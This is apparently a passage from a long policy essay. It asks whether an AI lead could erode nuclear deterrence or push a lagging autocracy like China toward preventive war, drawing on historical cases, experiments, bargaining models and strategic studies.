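Their result deserves more weight than Lemke's on this question because the theory is about expected power, but it's still weak evidence about AI. Levy points out that the standard data on national power, which count such things as armies, economies and populations, capture gradual change fairly well but sudden jumps badly. He lists several jumps that gave states a preventive motive but that these data don't adequately capture: Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, its planned army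 reforms and railway modernisation by 1917, Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear programme. A breakthrough in AI would be even harder to see in such data. The statistics are therefore better evidence about the danger of steady growth than about that of an intelligence explosion.

### What people do in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers don't have to guess what leaders expected, because they can tell the players exactly how power will shift. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had pairs of people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the rising player proposed how to divide 1 unit, and the declining player could accept the offer or fight. A fight in either stage decided who got both units and cost each player C. The declining player was more likely than the rising player to win a fight in the first stage, but less likely in the second.

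If the declining player wins with probability p₁ in the first stage, fighting at once is worth 2p₁ − C. The rising player can offer at most 1 unit in that stage. Once the declining player has accepted it, fighting in the second stage would put that unit at risk at poor odds, so the rising player can safely offer nothing more. Any earlier promise to share the second unit is therefore worthless, and the theory predicts war whenever

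**2p₁ − C > 1.**

With an 80% chance of winning, for example, the declining player should fight if the cost is below 0.6 units. The rising player cannot start a war in this game, so the declining player has no later attack to fear.

In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, people behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but the differences between treatments were far less sharp than it implies. People fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage. The effect of binding promises is the most direct evidence that the commitment problem itself causes conflict, although in theory they should have eliminated war entirely and they only reduced it.

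Some players also kept the peace where theory predicted war. Wars were less frequent when players could exchange messages before the game, or when the same two people played repeatedly. Very high costs of fighting almost eliminated war, provided that the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. Low costs made war more common. The condition on the first offer suggests that high costs alone may not prevent war if the rising side offers too little.

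In an earlier experiment, Dustin Tingley (2011) tested the role of patience by varying how much the future counted in a game that could continue indefinitely. Abbink and colleagues report that he found evidence that players fought more preventive wars when the future counted for more. This supports a surprising result of the bargaining models, in which patient states are more willing to fight over a shift in power. If China's leaders think in decades, as some people say, their long time horizon could make a preventive war more attractive when power is shifting.

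The experiments are good evidence that people understand the reasoning behind preventive war and sometimes act on it. They can't be used to estimate how often governments would, because the players knew the odds exactly and could lose only money, while governments have to guess the odds and most of the deaths are among their citizens.

### Germany in 1914

Supporters of both theories cite Germany before the First World War as evidence. Germany was rising relative to Britain, and by some measures it was nearly as strong as Britain, France and Russia combined. But German military leaders, Levy writes, feared that by 1917 they might be unable to win a war against Russia and France together, though they were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come. Russia expected to finish reforming its army and modernising its railways by about that date.

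The strongest evidence for a preventive motive comes from the German leaders themselves. In 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said he believed war was unavoidable "and: the sooner the better". Levy notes that political leaders and much of the public shared this fatalism. A government that thinks war is coming anyway compares war now with a worse war later, rather than with peace, which makes striking much easier to justify.

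The main rival explanation, from the historian Fritz Fischer, is that Germany fought an unprovoked war of aggression in order to expand. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as preventive. Fischer would use the term only if the other side actually intended to attack within a few years. Levy objects that this makes German guilt true by definition, since a preventive motive depends on what the attacker believes. Fischer's evidence of German ambition is harder to dismiss, though a government that wants to expand can also fear decline, because decline would end its chance to expand.

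Others emphasise the fear of revolution at home. The historian V. R. Berghahn describes a German elite that feared both internal chaos and external defeat, and saw an offensive war as the only way out. Levy thinks the two fears will often appear together, since economic decline can weaken both a state abroad and its rulers at home. This makes them hard to separate in the historical record.

There is strong evidence that fear of Russia affected the timing of the war, but much weaker evidence that Germany would have stayed at peace without that fear. Germany is also an imperfect model for an autocracy facing a democracy. Although the Kaiser, the chancellor and the generals controlled the decision for war, Germany had an elected parliament, and Russia, the country whose growth it feared most, was more autocratic.

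German leaders also did not want to look like the aggressor. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly because of how Britain might react and partly because he believed the Social Democrats would vote to fund only a defensive war. A lagging state with a preventive motive might similarly provoke a crisis, for example over Taiwan, and wait for the other side to make the first military move. Observers could then easily mistake a preventive war for an accident or self-defence.

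### Japan in 1941

Of the three cases, Japan's attack on the United States is the closest to the AI scenario, because an authoritarian government attacked a democracy that was already stronger and was pulling further ahead. Levy calls it an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars.

Japanese leaders worried that their navy would fall further behind America's and that their oil would run out. In 1940 Congress approved an enormous shipbuilding programme, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American navy's strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Japan also bought roughly 80% of its oil from the United States. After Japan occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the US government froze Japanese assets, which in practice stopped the oil. Japan had at most about two years of supplies, and the navy was using them up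 whether it fought or not.

Besides making Japan poorer, the embargo gave its gradual decline a deadline and made peace less valuable in the meantime. In the worked example, the rising state lets the declining state enjoy the whole stake until power shifts. Without that concession, a declining state that expects to have no chance later will fight with a chance of winning as low as 0.19, rather than 0.29. Copeland's account of 1941, as summarised in the introduction to Levy's article, combines better-now-than-later logic with a choice of the lesser of two evils. Levy adds that people tend to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so leaders who see every option as bad may choose a gamble they would otherwise reject.

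The main rival explanation is that Japan was already fighting a war of expansion. It had invaded China in 1937, and the United States had imposed its restrictions in response to Japan's conquests. Japan could probably have restored its oil supply by withdrawing from China and Indochina, but it was unwilling to. Fear of decline explains well why Japan attacked in December 1941 rather than two years later, but not why its leaders considered an empire in China worth a war with the United States.

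The Americans may also have had a preventive motive. Levy suggests that Japan was trying to secure its regional superiority while it still could, and that the United States used strong coercive measures partly to stop an expanding Japan from eroding its global position. Each government's policy worsened the decline that the other was trying to stop.

Like the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, American export controls on advanced chips deny a rival something its future power depends on. But the chip controls slow China's growth in computing power without setting a date by which it must act. Under an oil embargo, a country uses up its stockpile and then its ships stop. The chips China already owns keep working, and its companies can make more, though worse ones. The United States introduced its broad controls in October 2022, and four years later they have not led to war. A sudden embargo that disabled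 systems China already relied on would be more like the oil embargo.

### Russia in 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine also looks preventive in some respects. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and its allies trained and armed Ukraine's forces, which grew steadily stronger. In December 2021 Moscow demanded a legal guarantee that the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) would not expand further, a demand that a state worried about a commitment problem would make. NATO refused to rule out Ukrainian membership.

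In a speech on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin called NATO's expansion a matter of life and death for Russia. He said the Soviet Union had tried to avoid provoking Germany before the invasion of 1941, and that Russia would not make that mistake again. This is close to a textbook argument for preventive war, but a speech justifying an invasion is much weaker evidence of motive than a private document. Levy warns that a state may present a purely aggressive war as a necessary response to a growing threat.

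There are good reasons to doubt that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 mainly to stop NATO from moving closer. In an essay published in July 2021, Putin argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. In September 2022, Russia declared that it had annexed four more Ukrainian provinces. Ukraine had no date for joining NATO in early 2022, and when Finland joined in April 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, Russia did not attack. The comparison is not conclusive, because Russia's army was by then busy in Ukraine.

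Another explanation is that Russia misjudged its chances. Its forces drove towards Kyiv as if they expected the government to collapse within days. A leader who greatly overestimates the chance of an easy victory may attack even when the balance of power is hardly changing. In bargaining theory this is an information problem, and a better-informed Russian government might not have invaded, even without any promise from NATO.

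Ambition and miscalculation seem to explain more of Russia's war in Ukraine than of the Japanese case, although fear of losing Ukraine for good probably influenced the timing. Whether the war was preventive also depends on what counts as decline. Levy's definition covers only adverse shifts in relative military power. If Putin mainly feared that Ukraine would become permanently Western, the loss was largely political. China's leaders could have similar fears about Taiwan, and an AI lead that made reunification look impossible might matter to them more than the overall balance of power.

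### Whether fighting stops the decline

Preventive war makes sense only if it keeps the rival from becoming stronger, and past wars suggest that even a successful one mainly delays the rival's rise. Organski and Kugler found that countries that lost major wars made up their losses in less than two decades. By then all the combatants were about as strong as they would have been if the war had never happened.

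Most wars end without destroying either side. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, calculate that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, or 64%, stopped short of total military victory. If a commitment problem made peace impossible before the war, something must have changed to make peace possible while both sides could still fight. The standard commitment-problem account does not explain what changed.

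Leventoğlu and Slantchev model cases in which a surprise attack brings a large advantage. The victim would want to settle quickly, so it cannot credibly threaten a long war, and the attacker has less to fear. As the fighting destroys more of what is at stake, both sides have less reason to continue, and they may eventually be able to make peace. By then both can be worse off than if one of them had conceded everything at the start. In their model, a large, rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war, because its size depends partly on the strategies the two sides choose.

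The value of attacking a state that leads in AI depends on how long the attack would delay it. Levy notes that a limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Bombing would destroy data centres and chips, but the leading state would keep most of its researchers and probably copies of its models. A two-year delay could seem valuable to a government that expected to catch up in that time. The delay would be worth much less if the attack convinced the leading state to build faster and in better-protected places.

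### Declines that ended without war

Historians of the causes of war write less about governments that watched a rival grow stronger and did nothing dramatic, because there is less to explain. This makes the preventive motive look more dangerous than it is. The cases of Germany, Japan and Russia show that leaders can go to war while fearing decline, but not how often such fear leads to war. Estimating that would require counting all the governments that had the same fear, including those that adapted to it.

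Some large shifts in power did not lead to preventive war. Britain accepted the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century. The United States did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from acquiring nuclear weapons. Britain chose appeasement when Germany was rearming in the mid-1930s, and Levy considers Britain's belief that the shift was temporary the critical factor. That decision turned out badly, so peaceful acceptance is not always the safer choice for the declining state.

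A declining state can also find allies, build up its own forces or revive its economy instead of attacking, and Levy expects a preventive war to be less likely when these alternatives look promising. China's companies have stayed within months of the leading American AI models despite having far fewer advanced chips. Catching up is likely to look better to Beijing than fighting while it thinks it can keep this up, but the danger of war would grow if it lost that hope.

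The end of the Cold War may be the peaceful case most relevant to AI. The Soviet Union was an autocracy falling further behind a democratic rival in its economy and technology, including computers. Its leaders knew this, and in the late 1980s they responded by cutting arms, withdrawing from Afghanistan and allowing their Eastern European allies to break away. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" refers to the outcome of that decline. But the Soviet state did not survive it, and China's leaders have studied its collapse closely to avoid repeating it. The Soviet Union could also fall behind without fearing invasion, because it had thousands of nuclear weapons that the United States could not hope to destroy.

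## Whether an AI lead could cancel nuclear deterrence

China's nuclear weapons may allow it to fall behind in AI without fearing invasion, as the Soviet Union's did. This depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. As long as China keeps that ability, it could lose markets, influence and perhaps disputed territory because of an American lead in AI, but the United States could not try to conquer it without risking American cities. The same weapons make any war between the two countries far more destructive, which in the bargaining model widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

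If AI could take away China's second strike, that reassurance would disappear. Chinese leaders would expect to end up at the mercy of the United States and would have a reason to act while their deterrent still worked. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined this possibility in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and in a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think both the risks and the stakes of the AI competition will depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives or erodes.

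### China's nuclear forces

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025 and had been adding about 100 a year since 2023. The United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,300. In December 2025, the US Defense Department reported that China's total was in the low 600s through 2024, which suggests slower growth, but it still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

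China spreads its nuclear weapons across silos, road-mobile launchers, submarines and a small bomber force. According to SIPRI, it had finished or nearly finished about 350 new silos for intercontinental missiles by early 2025, and the US Defense Department thought more than 100 already held missiles. Six Chinese submarines carry ballistic missiles.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. A state with that policy depends heavily on weapons that can survive an attack. The Defense Department says China is also working towards launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles. China's force is much smaller than Russia's, so an AI-assisted first strike would threaten it sooner. But the force is growing and becoming harder to destroy before launch.

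### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

The leading state could try to destroy its rival's weapons, or cut them off from the leaders who control them, before the rival can fire. It could also build defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launches. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make a disarming strike possible. He writes that better sensors and analysis could find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the deterrent. He also imagines millions of missile interceptors.

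The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang share much of this view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says they think a state that gained a strategic monopoly through AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms. Rendall and colleagues count them among the analysts who worry that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers or produce a leak-proof missile defence.

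Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, mixed with the noise of shipping. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. AI might help by combining signals too weak to use separately, such as faint sounds, the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes detectable by satellite radar. But the attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time, because even one that survived might carry as many as 200 warheads.

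AI looks better suited to finding mobile launchers. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, and China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades, which provides pictures for training an AI system. In most unclassified studies, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. If AI makes that area smaller, the attacker needs fewer warheads per launcher.

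An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that autonomous weapons could disable command systems especially quickly. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible threat to these systems and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders to retaliate if an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union designed a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

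Missile defence has to find and hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, usually in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors.

A first strike and a missile defence would be more dangerous together than either would be alone. Suppose a strike destroys 90% of a force of 600 warheads, and the defences then stop 95% of the 60 that remain. On average three warheads get through, and the chance that none does is only about 5%. If the defences stop 99%, that chance rises to about 55%. (This assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently.)

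### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, whose 1995 article on war introduced the bargaining puzzle, thinks AI is unlikely to make either route work. His argument, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is meant to hold for superintelligence as well as for weaker systems. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but doubts that nuclear deterrence would be among the five worst problems in that case.

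A disarming strike has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at once. That takes thousands of steps, and sensors, missiles and people have to perform as planned in each one. Even an attacker that is very likely to destroy each target can be unlikely to destroy them all. If it has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it has only a 37% chance of destroying all of them. To raise that to 95%, it would need about a 99.95% chance against each launcher.

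Nobody can test a first strike before launching one. Operators of other very complex systems, such as air traffic control, learn from running them every day. Simulations of a first strike depend on assumptions that only a real strike could check, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why this matters. A first strike is worth attempting only if the prize is worth more than

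**V\* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π,**

where π is the probability that the strike fully disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the upfront cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth 102 when π is 50%, about 12 when π is 90%, and about 2 when π is 99%.

Suppose an AI system puts the chance of success at 99%, but the president sees a one-in-five chance that the system is wrong and the true figure is 50%. The overall probability falls to 89%, and the prize has to be worth about 13 instead of 2. The president's doubts about the estimate therefore account for much of the deterrence. The same article assumes that a rival facing a state with AGI would have no credible second strike, which Fearon disputes.

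The defender can also make the attacker's task harder, often cheaply. It can build dummy launchers, hang netting over roads or play submarine recordings underwater. It can isolate its command systems from outside networks and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. Fearon adds that intelligence does not help predict a truly random choice. If a general privately tosses a coin to decide between plans, the enemy's AI has no evidence of the choice until the order goes out. The crew of a mobile launcher could pick its next hiding place in the same way.

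If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to large lakes such as Lake Baikal or China's Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of the rival's navy.

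Fearon concludes that a lead in AI would not restore the old connection between strength and security. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, an intense conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or some actual nuclear damage. A weaker state can win if it cares more. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. China has far more to bid with, and its leaders would almost certainly care more about their survival than Americans would about removing them.

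### The limits of combining sensor data

Fearon builds on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a study of AI and nuclear war by Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. An attacker that tracks many targets must work out which readings from different sensors belong to the same object, a problem engineers call sensor fusion. If three sensors each detect the same ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up their readings. With 20 objects, the number rises to about 6 × 10³⁶. Fearon reports that Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the version of this problem in a disarming strike may be intractable even for quantum computers.

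Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right. Proofs of intractability usually concern finding the best answer in the worst case, while ordinary software often finds good approximate answers to problems that are very hard in theory. But approximate answers are less useful for tracking launchers than for most other tasks, because an attacker that loses track of two launchers out of 100 has failed to disarm its rival. The defender can also use decoys to create hard cases deliberately, and Geist expects AI to improve such deception.

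Better computing also cannot recover information that never reaches a sensor. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make this point in Lawfare, noting that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. Their argument applies most strongly to finding submarines by sound, and less to radar satellites that look for wakes or drones that follow a submarine from port.

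### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Fearon assumes that a threatened state can keep finding countermeasures, but it also has to pay for them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have so far been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

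His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of neutralising a weapon with the cost of adding one. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

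The figures do not quite support this. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut that Pimpale predicts would only bring the two sides level. His evidence comes partly from two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21% or 22% on sales and administration. If AI eliminated both expenses, the companies would still have to pay for production, which is 31% to 51% of the total, so their costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to make parts and assembly much cheaper. Pimpale shows that this is possible for some components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

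Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A country eight months behind in AI would get similar savings about eight months later, and the leading state would probably need years to deploy its satellites and interceptors. China's shortage of chips is a better reason to expect a lasting difference, because it would limit how many AI engineers China could run at once. Pimpale's scenario is therefore most plausible if the lead becomes much longer than it is now, and even then nobody could test the attack in advance.

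Pimpale and the sceptics agree that a decisive strategic advantage would require a state to avoid unacceptable retaliation. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines the advantage as disabling all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage, so disarming China would not be enough while Russia kept its own forces. A forthcoming manuscript by Coates uses a broader definition that covers all forms of power, not just nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports Coates's conclusion that even sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring such an advantage. The state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would depend on meeting a series of demanding technical conditions.

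### Whether the lagging state would have time to adapt

Countermeasures work only if a state adopts them in time. For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. The Soviet Union was slow to respond to a similar threat during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It was never good enough for a disarming strike.

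*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration, not a prediction, of how much faster submarine detection could improve. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier rate. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected for the end of that submarine's service life. The leading state could also undermine its own deterrent, since a sensor that finds Chinese submarines could find American ones once China had copied it.

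China could watch the United States launch thousands of interceptors or place sensors across the Pacific, and have years to respond. But software that extracts more from data the United States already collects might improve without any outward sign. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that there is unlikely to be an equivalent way to detect a breakthrough in AI.

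An intelligence explosion is therefore the hardest case for Fearon's argument. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, though they expect some obstacles to remain. Armed forces would still need time to test new systems and change their plans, and a leader would have to risk the country on an attack nobody had ever tried.

### A weaker deterrent and the race to restore it

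Fearon concedes that AI could make a first strike more effective, leaving fewer weapons for retaliation. He expects the threatened state to respond and thinks a planned surprise attack would remain unlikely. He is more concerned about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

Strategists disagree about how much a partial loss of deterrence matters. Most academics think destroying 90% of China's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation" see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think that being able to limit the damage would make American threats more credible. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Winter-Levy, damage limitation has long been US government policy. Beijing therefore has reason to worry about US advances that fall well short of enabling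 a perfect first strike.

The obvious response is to build more warheads and decoys and to keep more weapons ready to fire. These steps make a second strike more secure but can also make war more likely. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Officers who can fire without orders from the capital may do so by mistake, and a government that launches on warning may react to a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it an error. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, for example by letting it replace people like Petrov. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but this would be harder to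 maintain if either side thought human decisions had become too slow.

### What a second strike does not protect

Fearon's argument is mainly about conquest and coercion over vital interests. He accepts that AI could help a state take or defend territory that matters less to its rival. Taiwan is the hardest case to judge, because China and the United States might both be willing to risk nuclear war over it, and neither can be sure which of them would accept the greater risk. A large American lead in conventional weapons could end China's hopes of taking the island even if it posed no threat to the Chinese mainland.

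China could also lose its place as a great power without losing a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts China as nearly disempowered if the Communist Party falls or the country is no longer a great power. Neither outcome requires an invasion. If AI made the American economy many times larger than China's, Beijing could hardly threaten nuclear war to stop that growth.

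The historical record suggests that China could resist deliberate pressure from a much richer rival, though it does not show that China could avoid being left behind. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but have had little success forcing North Korea to give way on the issues it cares about most. He describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear powers as extremely mixed.

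Subversion is harder to deter than invasion or open coercion because it is gradual and hard to trace, so there may be no moment at which a nuclear threat would be believable. The Soviet Union still had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they did not help keep the Communist Party in power. Fearon discusses AI propaganda mostly as a threat to social trust, including in democracies. He considers it fanciful that AI could persuade a huge majority of people of any view its owner chose, and expects more distrust and division instead. That might still alarm a ruling party that depends on controlling information.

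## What the lagging autocracy would weigh before striking

If Chinese leaders thought that an American lead in AI threatened something their nuclear weapons could not protect, they might consider attacking the American AI industry before the lead grew too large. Burdette and Demelash studied such decisions for the RAND Corporation and later revised their paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the paper's four main variables, which are the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well each way of preventing it would work, what losses each would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Conflict can mean war or excessive demands by a rival that has become stronger. A Chinese government would also have to compare an attack with its other options.

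### What Chinese leaders believe about AI

The RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that deterrence depends less on the real pace and consequences of progress towards AGI than on what decision-makers believe about them. If Fearon is right that AI could not disarm a nuclear power but Beijing believes it could, Beijing has the same motive to attack as if he were wrong. A lead that really was decisive would not provoke an attack if Chinese leaders dismissed it.

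Mueller lists four things that advocates of AGI say it could give a state: military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences against even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's political system. China's leaders would not have to believe in all four to be afraid, and the last alone might be enough.

According to the passages that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Nobody outside China's leadership knows how many of its members think this. In his analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney puts the chance at about 70% that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. His estimate is partly a forecast, since he expects Chinese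 awareness of AI to grow a great deal in the coming years. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even spies who can report what a laboratory is doing cannot tell leaders how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power.

Exercises show how much can depend on this belief. In a series described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants recommended how the US government should respond to AGI, and those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that academics have been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves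 falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which cites the same game, says this happens regularly. But the game is about radically transformative AI, so its players start with a belief that real leaders may not hold.

People who advise governments therefore face what Clark calls a trap. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but it may also make an attack more likely. Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has little control over such claims, because AI companies have strong reasons to impress investors.

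### What Beijing wants from AI

In public, China does not behave as if it expects superintelligence to settle its rivalry with the United States. Rendall and colleagues point out that the AI competition does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in the policies the story supports.

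The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence. Beijing could make these goals state policy fairly quickly by giving the leading laboratories more money and chips and ordering them to keep their work secret.

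The lack of an obvious race is only partly reassuring. If Chinese leaders doubt that AGI is near, they have no reason to attack now, but they could change their minds when little time is left. If they plan to copy American advances, an attack would damage what they hope to copy. They could also be racing in secret, although a very large project would be hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. That belief would also make losing seem intolerable to Chinese leaders.

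### Whether time is running out

A government that believes a rival's AI will be decisive can still reasonably wait if it expects to have time to respond later. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. According to Clark, the revised RAND study likewise predicts that slow adoption would lower the risk, because lagging states would feel that they could still catch up.

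Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because gradual improvement would let other states build their own systems, or see the outcome coming and interfere long before the leader had won. A preventive attack is therefore most plausible at intermediate speeds, since China may not notice in time if progress is too fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow. Delaney's IAPS analysis puts the dangerous range at months to years. Rendall and colleagues expect the risk to be especially high if it became evident that the other side's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

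For now, Beijing has no obvious deadline for a strike. Chinese models have stayed roughly seven or eight months behind American ones, and the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide a superintelligence project, because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers. But a breakthrough inside the project would be harder to detect, so Chinese leaders could see no urgency for years and then learn, perhaps from a single intelligence report, that they had only a few months to act.

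### Whether an attack would stop the leader

A preventive attack could take many forms. In Mueller's account, the targets include laboratories, chip factories, data centres and power plants, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. The IAPS analysis lists the possible actions in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
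- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics over a wide area

Delaney considers the American industry's computing power very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, while Mueller thinks the industry's size and diversity already make it hard to attack effectively. Both could be right, since a few strikes might interrupt one company's largest training run but would not cripple the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build models at or near the frontier, so an attack on one of them would leave at least two others working.

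A simple calculation shows what a lagging state would need to believe. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds and L the amount that success would save the attacker. Let k be the direct cost of the attack, e the chance that it escalates to a major war, and D the damage from that war. The attack is worthwhile if

**s × L > k + e × D.**

The unit is again one period's benefit from the disputed stake. In the earlier example, the lagging state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after the current period, so it loses 0.4 units in each later period. With d = 0.9, those periods are worth 9 units in total, so preventing the shift for good saves L = 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 units. Suppose the state loses k = 0.2 units by attacking, and the attack has a 5% chance of starting a war in which it would lose D = 20 units. D is twice the value of the whole stake because a nuclear war would destroy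 far more than the stake itself.

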